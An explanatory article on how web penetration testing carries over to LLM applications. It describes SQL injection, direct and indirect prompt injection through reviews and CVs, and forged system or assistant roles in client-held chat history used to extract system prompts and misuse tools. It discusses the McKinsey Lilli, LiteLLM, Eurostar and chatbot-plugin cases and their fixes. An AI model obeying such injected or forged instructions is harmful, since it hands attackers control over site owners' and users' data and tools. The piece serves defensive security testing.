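# Which web application penetration testing methods carry over to language model applications

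## How web application testing works and how a language model application is built

Web application penetration testers attack a website or online service, with the owner's permission, to find its security flaws before a hostile party does. Their settled routine is to take a request that a browser sent to the server, alter it, send it again and examine the response. Many of the applications they now test contain a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. A language model application is a web application that builds prompts from several sources, sends them to such a model, and shows or acts on the output. The model can reply differently to identical requests, and its errors are often fluent sentences with the wrong content, where older software would have crashed or printed an error. Testers disagree about how much of their routine still works on these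 applications.

Some security practitioners see few fundamentally new problems in language model applications. Walton (2025), in *Getting Started Using LLMs in Application Testing With an MVP*, takes the view of a traditional web tester and lists the familiar concerns of injection attacks, forged requests and missing authorization checks. Walton treats the model and its output as one more link in the attack chain. Existing tools should handle much of this, Walton argues, and a tester should be able to start on the first day of an assessment instead of spending six hours scripting and starting on the second. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, gives developers similar advice. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends that they "treat the model as any other user" and check its output before passing it to a database or a browser. Brauchler (2024),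 in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, had already gone further by classing the model as a potential attacker and arguing that designers should not give it any access they would refuse a real attacker.

Others think the routine was designed for a different kind of system. cirosec's *Penetration Testing LLM Web Apps* (2026), a security company's account of its recent audits, claims that these applications have attack surfaces that traditional methods were not designed to evaluate. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) makes the same criticism of test suites built for deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

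The two camps agree that conventional testing applies to the code around the model, but disagree about the model itself. Walton excludes false statements by the model, brand damage and intellectual property problems, and says that testing for them takes classifiers and scoring tools too complex for a web tester's usual kit. NVISO grants that traditional testing still applies to login, rate limits, input checks and output filters. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists conventional penetration testing and AI security testing as separate strategies, but tells teams to combine them for systems that act through tools. Judging the disagreement about the model requires a closer look at how web testing works and how the application is built.

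### The tester's loop

The central tool is an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the web server and lets the tester read, hold and change the traffic. The usual choice is PortSwigger's Burp Suite. NCC Group's *AutoRepeater*, which introduces an add-on for Burp, calls Burp the de facto tool of the trade.

The tester begins by using the site as a customer would, while the proxy keeps a log. According to PortSwigger's *HTTP history*, the log's columns include the address, whether the request carried parameters, the length of the response in bytes, and the status code, a three-digit number the server uses to report how the request went. From this log, the tester picks a normal request that carries some input and uses it as the base request.

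Next the tester chooses payload positions. A payload is a test input meant to provoke a revealing or unsafe response, and a payload position is where it goes. In Burp's Intruder tool, the tester puts a pair of marker characters around a value. According to PortSwigger's *Burp Intruder payload positions*, that value can be in the web address, the body of the request, a cookie, the filename of an upload, structured data or the name of the server. Intruder then replaces the markers and the value between them with a payload. The rest of the request stays the same, so if the response changes, the payload is the likely cause.

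The payloads usually come from a wordlist, a file of test strings that the tester picks to suit the target. *Burp Intruder*, a guide to the tool by the security firm Trail of Bits, suggests wordlists specific to a kind of flaw, a technology or a human language. Intruder sends one request per payload and puts the results in a table.

The tester then compares responses to infer whether a change in the input changed the application's behaviour, which is called response diffing. Because a thousand pages are too many to read closely, the tester sorts the table by length, status code or response time and looks at the outliers. In Trail of Bits' example, nearly every response has a length of 1565 and one has a length of 1337, so the payload that produced the shorter response is worth investigating.

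An outlier may still be an accident, such as a server that was briefly overloaded. The tester resends the request unchanged to see whether the odd result returns, then varies it by hand to learn what causes it. PortSwigger's *Reissue requests with Burp Repeater* demonstrates this on a fake shopping site whose pages take a product number. The site returns a product page if the number exists and a "Not Found" page if it doesn't. If the tester sends letters instead, the server fails and returns a long error report that includes the name and version of the site's software framework. An attacker could look up known flaws in that version, so the tester has confirmed a small information leak.

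A tester can use the same loop to check permissions by recording a request as one user and resending it as another to see whether the server rejects it. NCC Group describes this work as a tedious cycle of "change request and resend" that can miss flaws when done by hand, and wrote AutoRepeater to automate it.

### A quotation mark and a database error

The textbook case is SQL injection, in which input from a visitor changes the meaning of a database query. (SQL is the language of most such queries.) PortSwigger's *SQL injection* uses a shop where customers browse by category. When a customer clicks on "Gifts", the word travels to the server in the web address, and the server pastes it into a query:

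`SELECT * FROM products WHERE category = 'Gifts'`

The tester records that click as the base request, marks the word "Gifts" as the payload position, and sends a variant with a single quotation mark added at the end. The server pastes that in too:

`SELECT * FROM products WHERE category = 'Gifts''`

The quotation marks no longer pair up, so the database cannot find the end of the text and rejects the query. A carelessly written site then shows the visitor a database error instead of the gifts. US-CERT's *Practical SQLi Identification* (2012) describes the same weakness in a login form whose query works correctly only if the password contains no single quotation mark.

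The tester compares the two responses, a product page and an error, then replays the second request and gets the error every time. To confirm that the input reaches the query as code, PortSwigger recommends sending one variant that the database would evaluate to the original value and another that it would evaluate to a different value. If the first consistently returns the normal page and the second consistently does not, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. PortSwigger's *Testing for SQL injection vulnerabilities with Burp Suite* describes the same test with a wordlist and adds other signs to look for, such as extra products on the page or a delay.

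The repair is just as straightforward with a parameterized query. The programmer sets the query's structure in advance and passes the visitor's input separately, so the database treats a quotation mark as an ordinary character in a category name that does not exist. The tester can replay the old request after the repair to confirm that the error is gone. All of this depends on the database applying a strict grammar and treating the same string the same way every time.

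### Oracles and coverage

An oracle is the rule or instrument that decides whether a test found a flaw. In the shop example the database error is a strong hint, and the consistent difference between the two follow-up variants settles the matter. A response of unusual length is a much weaker signal, good for choosing what to replay and useless as a verdict. Web testers have other good oracles besides. They can send a payload that makes a vulnerable database pause and then time the response, or one that makes the server contact a machine under the tester's control and then wait for the contact. (Brauchler's "oracle attacks" use the word in another sense, for attacks that draw out hidden information through a series of yes-or-no answers.)

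Some language model applications give the tester a similarly simple way to tell whether an attack worked. Walton tried Intruder on Prompt Golf, a public puzzle site built around a model, using a second model to write the payloads. The site prints a fixed marker on the page when a player succeeds, so Walton had Intruder extract that part of every response into a column and watched for the marker. None of the seven attempts succeeded. Seven is too few to show much about the attack, but the check needed no new code and no judgement about meaning. Walton suggests that in a real assessment the tester might watch the same column for another customer's account number. This check works when the tester knows in advance what a successful attack will look like on the page.

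Coverage measures how much of the system, or of its behaviour, the tests have exercised. A web tester counts what is visible from outside: endpoints (the addresses where the server accepts requests), the parameters each one takes, and the user roles allowed to call it. A shop with 30 endpoints, four parameters per endpoint and three roles (visitor, customer, staff) has 360 combinations, which the tester can check one by one.

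Fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs, has another way of measuring coverage. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which branches of the code each input reaches, a branch being one of the paths the program can take at a decision point. It keeps the inputs that reach new branches and mutates them further. A web tester who has sent 500 payloads to the category parameter will consider it covered, although the code may contain a branch for clearance sales that none of them triggered. Trail of Bits also calls Intruder a fuzzer, but Intruder has access only to requests and responses, so it can't record which branches an input reaches.

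### One message through a shop chatbot

Suppose the same shop adds a support chatbot. It can answer questions using the shop's help pages and product reviews, and it can look up orders. A logged-in customer types, "Where is order 1042?"

| Step | What happens to the message | Code or model |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | A script on the page puts the question into a request, along with the cookie that identifies the customer | Code |
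| Server | The server checks the cookie, enforces a limit on messages and loads the conversation so far | Code |
| Retrieval | A search function finds passages in the help pages and reviews that seem relevant | Code |
| Prompt assembly | The server joins the system prompt, the history, the retrieved passages, the question and a description of the order-lookup tool | Code |
| First model call | The model generates a tool call: the name of the lookup function and the number 1042 | Model |
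| Tool call | The server reads the tool call, runs the database query and adds the result to the prompt | Code |
| Second model call | The model generates a reply from the longer prompt | Model |
| Display | The server returns the reply and the browser turns it into formatted text | Code |

cirosec describes much the same chain as typical of the chatbots it audits, and PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks* sets out the exchange around the tool in similar steps. Six of the eight rows are ordinary deterministic code. The retrieval row needs a small qualification, because many search functions use a model of their own to compare meanings, but that model writes no text, and the same question put to the same collection will normally bring back the same passages.

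This application differs most from an ordinary shop in how it assembles the prompt. It joins the system prompt, help pages written by staff, reviews that anyone with an account can post, and the customer's question into a single text. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which might be to stay polite and discuss only the shop.

In a tool call, the model only produces structured text, and the server decides what to do with it. The model never touches the database. A check is therefore needed that order 1042 belongs to the customer who is asking. PortSwigger advises developers to put that check in the application and never to rely on the model to enforce it. cirosec reports that back ends often skip it and reach the data through one generic account with far too much access, without verifying the user's rights. The result resembles an old web flaw in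 which changing a number in a request brings up another person's record.

A tester can examine such a check without involving the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending handwritten tool calls directly to the layer that controls access, and querying the search index directly with different users' credentials. The web tester's loop still works here because the lookup function returns the same answer for the same arguments. If it returns order 1042 to the wrong customer, replaying the request will reproduce the error. These tests don't measure how easily someone could get the model to request the wrong order.

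The display step is also ordinary code, but it can cause problems for the tester's tools. Many chat applications send replies in fragments as the model produces them, and Walton notes that this does not fit easily with Intruder, which expects one complete response to each request.

The chatbot may add only one endpoint to the tester's coverage sheet, with one important parameter, the message. Order queries, complaints and attempts to extract the system prompt all go through that parameter.

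### Sampling and prompt injection

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and the temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, but the output can still vary because of how servers group and round their calculations.

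Two of the shop's customers who ask the same question may therefore get differently worded replies. One reply might be "Your order left our warehouse on Tuesday" and another "Order 1042 shipped on Tuesday and should reach you by Friday." The difference in length has no security meaning. In the category search, a tester who saw a similar difference would have immediately turned to the replay tool.

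Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how developers assemble prompts. They join their own instructions to untrusted content, then trust the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary and predict the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so David C warns web testers against relying on the comparison with SQL injection.

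The injection is direct if the attacker sends the text to the application, such as by typing it into the shop's chat box. It is indirect if the application reads the text from other content. David C's example is a recruiting system that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In the shop, the natural place for an indirect injection is a product review. The review has no effect until another customer asks about that product, perhaps months later, and the retrieval step pulls the review into the prompt. Web testers already know delayed payloads from SQL injection, where a payload can sit in a database until a later query uses it. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to deliver the payload by the real route and to confirm that retrieval finds it before testing whether the model follows it. In the shop, the tester would therefore alter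 the request that posts the review and look for the effect in another customer's chat.

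## McKinsey's Lilli: ordinary web flaws in an AI platform

Lilli is an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff to chat with a language model, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. On February 28, 2026, a startup called CodeWall attacked Lilli with an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and gained read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours.

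McKinsey has confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability, but nearly all the technical detail comes from CodeWall, which sells the agent and ends its post by inviting companies to get in touch. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, described himself as the only employee. Price told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack cost $20 in model usage.

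The case involves two language models. CodeWall's model did the testing, while Lilli's model belonged to the target, and nobody had to attack it.

### From public documentation to the database

The agent first found documentation on the open internet for Lilli's API, the set of endpoints through which other programs use the service. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints. Most required a login, but 22 did not. Such documentation gives a web tester a ready-made list of endpoints to check. The tester can find the unprotected ones by sending each documented request without credentials and seeing which ones the server answers.

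One of the 22 endpoints saved users' search queries to the database. It accepted them as JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. If the shop in the earlier examples kept a similar record, its page might send this:

`{"search": "red scarf", "category": "Gifts"}`

The field names, which CodeWall calls keys, are "search" and "category". The customer supplies the values and a script on the page supplies the names, so a programmer can easily forget that anyone with an intercepting proxy can rewrite the names too.

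CodeWall says that Lilli's programmers handled the values safely, with a parameterized query, but pasted the field names into the query's text. Parameterization could not have protected the names, because column names are part of the query's structure. D'Angelo, a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, cites OWASP's guidance on this point in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* and considers CodeWall's account plausible. A program that takes column names from a request needs another defence, such as a fixed list of accepted names.

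The agent spotted the mistake because the server returned database errors that repeated its field names word for word. Lilli's errors revealed more than the one in the shop's category search. CodeWall counts fifteen further rounds, with each error message revealing a little more about the query's structure, until the server returned live data. Testers usually work in this kind of loop, and because the database was deterministic, the agent could attribute a new error to whatever it had just changed.

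CodeWall calls these rounds "blind", which is slightly odd. Testers normally use the word when the server shows neither results nor errors and they have to work out the data slowly, bit by bit, for example from page load times. The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026) suggests that the verbose error messages sped up the discovery, but finds too little technical detail in the post to support the claim of full access in two hours and fifteen rounds.

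### Why the scanner missed it

Price also ran ZAP, a free scanner that automatically sends known payloads to a web application, but it did not find the flaw. CodeWall says standard tools wouldn't flag an injection in this position, whereas its agent "doesn't follow checklists."

ZAP's default settings may be enough to explain why it missed the flaw. In December 2025, ten weeks before the attack on Lilli, a user asked on ZAP's forum how to test both the names and the values in a JSON request for a different kind of flaw, cross-site scripting (XSS). Project leader Simon Bennetts replied in the thread, *How to Perform all XSS Attacks on POST Body* (2025), that ZAP by default attacks the values but not the parameter names, because testing the names would typically double the scan time and usually isn't effective. Users can test the names with an optional script. ZAP's manual page *Options Active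 Scan Input Vectors screen* warns that leaving out some elements of a request may cause the scanner to miss vulnerabilities.

CodeWall has not published the ZAP settings it used. If it used the defaults, ZAP probably never put a payload where the flaw was, and the comparison is very weak evidence that agents are better than scanners. A human tester could also have marked the field name as a payload position in Burp Intruder, if they had a reason to try it. The agent deserves credit for noticing the repeated field name and following it up without being told to.

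Price told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the problem for more than two years. However, the endpoints may not have been public for all that time. In the Hacker News thread *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an anonymous commenter who claimed inside knowledge wrote that Lilli had been reachable only through the company's private network at least until about a year earlier. Nobody has confirmed this. If the claim is true, some of the earlier testers were examining a system with a much smaller attack surface.

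### What was reachable and what was read

CodeWall says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. It also found 95 model configurations, which included system prompts, and 3.68 million passages from the documents Lilli searches to answer questions.

Another finding was an access control flaw of the kind that would show order 1042 to the wrong customer in the shop. Testers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). CodeWall's agent combined it with the SQL injection to read individual employees' search histories. The usual test for an IDOR is to resend one user's request as another user. The result is unusually easy to judge, because the server either returns the private record or doesn't.

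McKinsey told the Financial Times and The Stack that it had fixed the vulnerability within hours, and that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorized party.

Both accounts could be true. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* distinguishes between data an attacker could have reached, data they read and data they took away. CodeWall's large numbers describe data that could have been reached, while McKinsey's statement is about data someone accessed. An attacker can learn that a table has 46.5 million rows without reading any of them. McKinsey's statement also covers only client data, so it doesn't rule out that the agent read information about employees, and CodeWall describes the moment when the first real employee identifier appeared. CodeWall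 says it kept its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and measure its extent.

The accounts conflict over the 728,000 files. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that CodeWall had reached only a list of file names, and that the files were in separate storage and "never at risk". CodeWall's post implies that anyone who knew where to look could have downloaded them. Neither side has published anything that would settle the matter.

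CodeWall released no screenshots, payloads or sample records. Price wrote on Hacker News that a language model had drafted most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. McKinsey would presumably have objected to an invented breach, so the flaw and the repair seem well established. CodeWall is the only source for the counts and the two-hour timeline.

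CodeWall's permission to run the test is also in doubt. Price had asked a model to suggest high-profile organisations that publish rules for reporting security flaws, and the model picked McKinsey. Price believes that following those rules counts as explicit authorization, but he asked McKinsey for safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action, only when he reported the flaw. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* objects that a disclosure policy is not blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody has shown that McKinsey's policy covered Lilli. In an ordinary engagement, the tester and the client would agree in a contract on what the tester may do before testing began.

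### System prompts in the database

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote on Hacker News that he had hoped the Lilli attack would be a high-profile example of it but got "a run-of-the-mill SQL injection". The Stack quotes a similar comment from Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, who said these were classic application security failures that "just happened to reach an AI system." Web testers knew about all of these flaws long before chatbots. A team that only typed prompts into Lilli's chat box would probably have found none of them.

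The consequences were less conventional, because Lilli kept its system prompts in the same database. An attacker who can write to the table where an application stores its prompts can change the model's instructions for every later conversation without deploying new code.

Prompt injection may or may not work on a given try, whereas an attacker with write access to the system prompt can replace the developer's instructions outright. The model then follows the new prompt as it would any system prompt, and the conversation contains no injected instruction for a filter to catch. The change would also affect everyone on the platform.

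CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have used this write access to skew financial advice, make the model include confidential information in its replies or remove its safety rules. These scenarios are hypothetical. CodeWall does not report changing a prompt, and it has published no evidence of the write access. Rai refers to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall's figure is for model configurations, and it doesn't specify how many of them an attacker could have rewritten.

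A company that logs changes to its database or keeps old versions of its prompts might well notice a changed prompt. CodeWall's claim that such a change "leaves no log trail" is therefore too strong, as *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* points out. A tester can check for these logs and saved versions without sending the model any messages. D'Angelo recommends that audits cover prompts, retrieval rules and access settings wherever an application stores them as editable rows. The retrieval rules matter because someone who edits them can change which documents reach the model, and so change its answers without changing the system prompt.

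Web testers mainly need to adjust how they rate findings. CodeWall says that write access to a table of text snippets in Lilli gave control over the text that governed the AI system's answers to a workforce of 43,000. The same access might look like a minor problem in an ordinary application.

### Similar flaws elsewhere

CodeWall then tested McKinsey's two main rivals. In *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, its agent again found public API documentation, which listed 372 endpoints, including one that ran database queries for anyone who sent them. That endpoint's account could also write to the database, so an attacker could have altered the data that informed BCG's advice. In *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent found a working username and password in a script that the site sent to every visitor. It then reached 9,989 conversations with an AI chatbot through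 an endpoint that returned query results in error messages. CodeWall reports three successes out of three, but it chose the targets because it expected them to have the same problems, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are.

Another security company reached a similar result without an AI agent. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent* describes how the news about Lilli prompted Rehme, Piontek and Marx to examine a large organisation's public AI assistant. They sent one malformed request, and the server returned a detailed error page meant for developers, which contained the system prompt and an administrator's username and password. With these, the researchers could read every conversation and change the assistant's configuration. They do not name the organisation, which has since fixed the problems, so outsiders cannot check this account either.

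A flaw in LiteLLM is much better documented. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from an application to various model providers and holds the credentials for them. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), the official advisory for CVE-2026-42208, the gateway pasted the caller's API key, a secret string sent in a request header to identify the caller, into a database query. An attacker without a valid key could read the gateway's database and might be able to modify it. The advisory rates the flaw critical and credits Tencent YunDing Security Lab with discovering it. Dholakia and Jaffer, in LiteLLM's own notice, *Security Update*, add that the report came through the company's bug bounty program and that the practical impact depends on how each customer has set up the gateway.

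The mistake in LiteLLM was more basic than the one in Lilli, because the programmers had failed to parameterize an ordinary value. It was still awkward to find from outside, since a request without a valid key reached the vulnerable query through the error-handling code. A tester who sent only valid keys could have tested every endpoint and missed it. The fix was the standard one, a parameterized query.

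SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attacks 36 hours after the advisory appeared in GitHub's database. The attackers went directly to three tables that hold API keys, credentials for model providers and configuration settings. Sysdig did not confirm a successful compromise and saw no sign that anyone had used stolen keys.

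## Chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites: where test inputs go

CodeWall's agent found Lilli's flaw in the field names of a JSON request, a payload position that testers often skip. Chatbots add other positions that are easy to miss. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of them, looked at ordinary public websites and examined 17 third-party plugins that let a site owner add a chatbot with little technical skill. The plugin sends each visitor's message to a commercial model, such as one of OpenAI's, and returns its reply.

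Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, the most popular software for building websites, and the other ten work on any site. To find out who used them, the researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces that each plugin leaves in a page's code. The August 2024 archive covered 38.3 million domains, and 10,417 of them had such a trace. By April 2025 the count had reached 17,474. In a spot check of 200 of these sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered. A common reason for failure was that the owner had used up their OpenAI quota.

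The researchers installed every plugin on their own test site, added product pages from well-known shops, and read the traffic between browser and server. Web testers also start by reading traffic, using an intercepting proxy. Reading the traffic was enough to show that four plugins exposed the system prompt in plain text and one exposed the site owner's OpenAI API key to every visitor.

### Conversation history as a parameter

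A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the application has to send it the conversation so far along with each new message. Every message in that history has a role, a label for where it came from. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the user role for the visitor, the assistant role for the model's own earlier replies, and the tool role for the results of tool calls. In the shop chatbot, a single message might look like this:

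`{"role": "user", "content": "Where is order 1042?"}`

AI companies train their models to give system messages the most authority and to trust user messages and tool results less. This training, called the instruction hierarchy, works only if each message is labeled correctly.

Eight of the 17 plugins kept the conversation history in the visitor's browser, which sent it back to the server with each new message. None of the eight checked that the history was genuine, so anyone with a proxy could rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies. In seven of the plugins, they could also add a message in the system role. About 8,000 of the websites used one of these eight plugins.

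Web testers know this flaw as parameter tampering. In the textbook example, a shop stores an item's price in a hidden field on the order form and charges whatever price the browser sends back. The programmer trusts the value because the shop's own page supplied it. In a chat request, the browser likewise sends back the role and text of every past message, and the server trusts them. A tester who marks only the newest message as a payload position will miss all of these values. This is an easy mistake because the chat window lets a visitor edit only that message.

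The researchers tested the flaw on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most popular plugin. When they asked for the system prompt in a user message, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. A forged system message raised this to 56% and a forged assistant message to 55%, and at least one attempt worked on 219 sites (73%). The researchers did not have the original prompts to compare with, so they counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that looked like instructions to a chatbot. A model could invent such sentences, but most of the extracted prompts were probably real, because 76% of them largely reproduced a known template. The site owners had not agreed to the test beforehand, although the researchers put contact details in every request and offered ways to opt out.

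Kaya and colleagues report that forged histories made it 3 to 8 times easier to get unintended behaviour, such as writing code, out of a chatbot. They attribute this to how companies train models to resist injection. The training examples show users trying to override the system message, and the model learns to refuse those attempts. Changing one word, "user" to "system", makes the model treat the same text as a system message, which it has learned to follow. The gain depends on the starting rate, and on the live sites the success rate for system prompts rose more than fiftyfold.

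This problem has two standard repairs. The server can keep the history itself and accept only the new message from the browser, or it can attach a digital signature to each message, a code that nobody can produce without the server's secret key, and reject any history with a wrong signature. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) recommends the same two repairs to companies that offer models as a service. According to the paper, most of them leave the history to the client because this makes the service easier to scale.

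Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested an integrity check on stored history. It caught all 126 alterations for each model and raised no false alarms, whereas classic defences that look for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. An integrity check gives the same answer every time, so a tester can verify it with an ordinary web application test, without considering the model's reply. If the plugin signs its messages, the tester changes one word in an old message and sees whether the server rejects the request.

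If a chatbot's server uses signatures to detect altered messages, they have to cover the whole conversation history. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a test of the train operator's chatbot by the security firm Pen Test Partners. The browser sent the full conversation with each new message, but the server checked only the latest message's signature. The tester, Ross Donald, sent a harmless latest message along with an altered earlier one and got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. Eurostar has since fixed the flaw.

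mldangelo, a blogger who works on the testing tool Promptfoo, doubts that the Eurostar finding deserves to be called a vulnerability. The chatbot had no tools and no access to private data, and some AI companies publish their system prompts anyway. On this view, an editable history matters only if the model can do or reveal something that the visitor can't. That seems right as a way to rate severity, but the rating can go out of date quickly. The most popular plugin in the study introduced tools in February 2025, and by April Kaya and colleagues had found 144 of its chatbots using them. Of these, 42 had tools that the site owners had set up themselves, for jobs such as order tracking.

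The researchers told the makers of all eight plugins about the flaw in October 2024. The maker of the most popular one moved the history to its server by December. Another maker replied that some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, and only added a log warning. The other six plugins still had the flaw at publication. In the April 2025 count, about 5,700 sites used one of the seven unfixed plugins. Two of these seven, the most popular WordPress plugins in the study, each had more than ten published vulnerabilities of familiar kinds such as SQL injection, so people had clearly been testing them, but the editable history went unnoticed for nearly two years.

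Some software libraries now block part of the attack. Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0*, the upgrade guide for a toolkit for building AI applications, says the new version rejects system messages in the message list by default, because a user who can edit the list could override the developer's instructions. This default doesn't stop forged assistant messages, which worked almost as well on the live sites.

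Changes by the model providers have made results harder to interpret. In the study, Anthropic's models accepted only one system message, at the top of the conversation, so plugins usually got an error if an attacker added another. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how developers can now add system messages later in a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8. A plugin that trusts the browser's role labels could therefore pass on forgeries that earlier Claude models would have rejected. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that the company has also begun to restrict edits to the conversation around a record of the model's reasoning, to prevent others from training models on Claude's output. Anthropic can return an error when an earlier message has changed, so a tester who alters the history and gets an error has to find out whether the plugin or the model provider rejected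 it.

### Success rates by role

For their controlled experiments, Kaya and colleagues built a chatbot that acted as a sales agent for a water bottle company, using 35 of the company's real product pages. They ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and tried three attacks. In the first, they asked for the system prompt. In the second, they asked for computer code, as an example of unrelated work at the owner's expense. In the third, they tried to misuse a notification tool to send an attacker's link to a whole organisation.

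They also compared three system prompts. The basic one described the sales job, and the hardened one also forbade tasks outside that job. These two followed templates they had found in 36% and 33% of the live prompts, respectively. The third added an explicit ban on coding to the hardened prompt. They ran each combination ten times at temperature 0.5.

Only the five OpenAI models accepted extra system messages, so the fairest comparison of the roles uses those models. Each percentage below is based on 50 attempts.

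| Attack | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal system prompt | Basic | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| | Hardened | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| | Hardened, coding banned | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Write code | Basic | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| | Hardened | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| | Hardened, coding banned | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse notification tool | Basic | 30% | 4% | 2% |
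| | Hardened | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| | Hardened, coding banned | 60% | 36% | 2% |

The researchers summarize that attempts to get unauthorized tasks such as coding done succeed 25–100% of the time when an attacker can break the role boundaries, and 0–25% of the time when the plugin enforces them. The first range fits the forged system messages in the table, but forged assistant messages succeeded less often. Individual models also fall outside the second range. With the basic prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the code in all ten runs when an ordinary user message asked for it.

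Hardening the system prompt clearly helped against the coding attack, especially when the prompt mentioned coding, but it did nothing to stop forged system messages from extracting the prompt. It also failed to protect the notification tool. Across all 11 models, attempts to misuse the tool through ordinary user messages succeeded about 37% of the time, whichever system prompt was in place. This is probably because sending notifications is part of the chatbot's job, so a ban on unrelated tasks doesn't cover it. When the researchers added rules against misuse to the tools' own instructions, attack success fell by 40% to 75%.

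In the table, tool misuse through forged system messages rose from 30% to 60% with hardening, but this is probably weaker evidence of a doubling than it appears. For most combinations of model and prompt, the attack succeeded in either all ten runs or none, so repeating the runs added little information. The increase came from two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which went from almost never misusing the tool to always doing so. A different wording of the attack might have caused the same change in other models.

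The researchers tried five wordings of each attack on some of the models and used the best one, which raises the success rates somewhat. But they did not use advanced attacks, and a determined attacker would try more than five wordings. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### Reviews as payload positions

Fifteen of the plugins can read the owner's website and use its text to answer questions. In the researchers' tests, all fifteen collected whatever text was visible on a page, including customer reviews, without separating the owner's words from other people's.

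Testers can therefore also place payloads in the reviews, outside the chat request, for the same kind of stored injection as in the shop example. The site may respond to a posted review with only a thank-you page, so comparing these responses in Intruder would reveal nothing about the chatbot.

Most of the plugins reread the site periodically, so a new review may take a while to reach the chatbot. At least one, however, copies the visitor's current page into the prompt immediately. Only two of the fifteen plugins show the site owner which passages the chatbot retrieved. With the rest, a tester who sees no effect may not know whether the model ignored the payload or never received it. For a few of these plugins, the owner can find out from the model provider's logs.

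Kaya and colleagues wanted to know how many real shops had this problem. They considered it unethical to plant text on other people's sites, so they used reviews that were already there. They picked 100 shops at random from those with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin, and found 36 that displayed customer reviews. They asked those 36 chatbots questions such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen gave details from the review, which showed that a customer's text had reached the model.

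This is a good design for testers to copy because an existing review works as a harmless marker. The 13% result comes from a sample of 100 shops, so the true share for this plugin could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and other plugins may differ. The researchers probably missed some cases, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. They also didn't test whether the 13 chatbots would follow instructions in a review.

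The instruction hierarchy would offer some protection if plugins gave retrieved text the tool role, but only one of the fifteen did. Seven used the system role, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the developer's instructions. Four used the assistant role and three the user role. The evidence for some of these classifications is fairly weak, because where the researchers had no logs, they asked the chatbot on their test site which role a passage had and took the majority of five answers.

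In the matching experiment, a planted review tried to make the water bottle chatbot search the web for a rival brand and show the results to a customer. Averaged over the 11 models, this worked in 6% to 13% of attempts when the retrieved text had the tool role, and in 32% to 41% when the plugin added the text to the end of the system prompt. Some of the more capable models did worst with the system prompt placement, and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the review in nearly every run. The researchers suspect that a model that is better at following instructions also follows the attacker's. Putting tags around the retrieved text helped OpenAI's models resist the review, but when the text had the assistant role, Google's models obeyed the review more often with tags.

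No fix for this flaw is as complete as signing the history. Kaya and colleagues suggest keeping customers' text out of what the chatbot reads, and they built a tool that uses a model to find customer-written text on a page. On ten shops, it found the right parts with one false positive, for about five cents per page. But a chatbot that never reads reviews can't answer questions about them, and the conference's reviewers noted that nobody had tested the defence against attackers who adapt to it. The researchers reported the problem to the makers of the two most popular plugins, and neither took steps to fix it.

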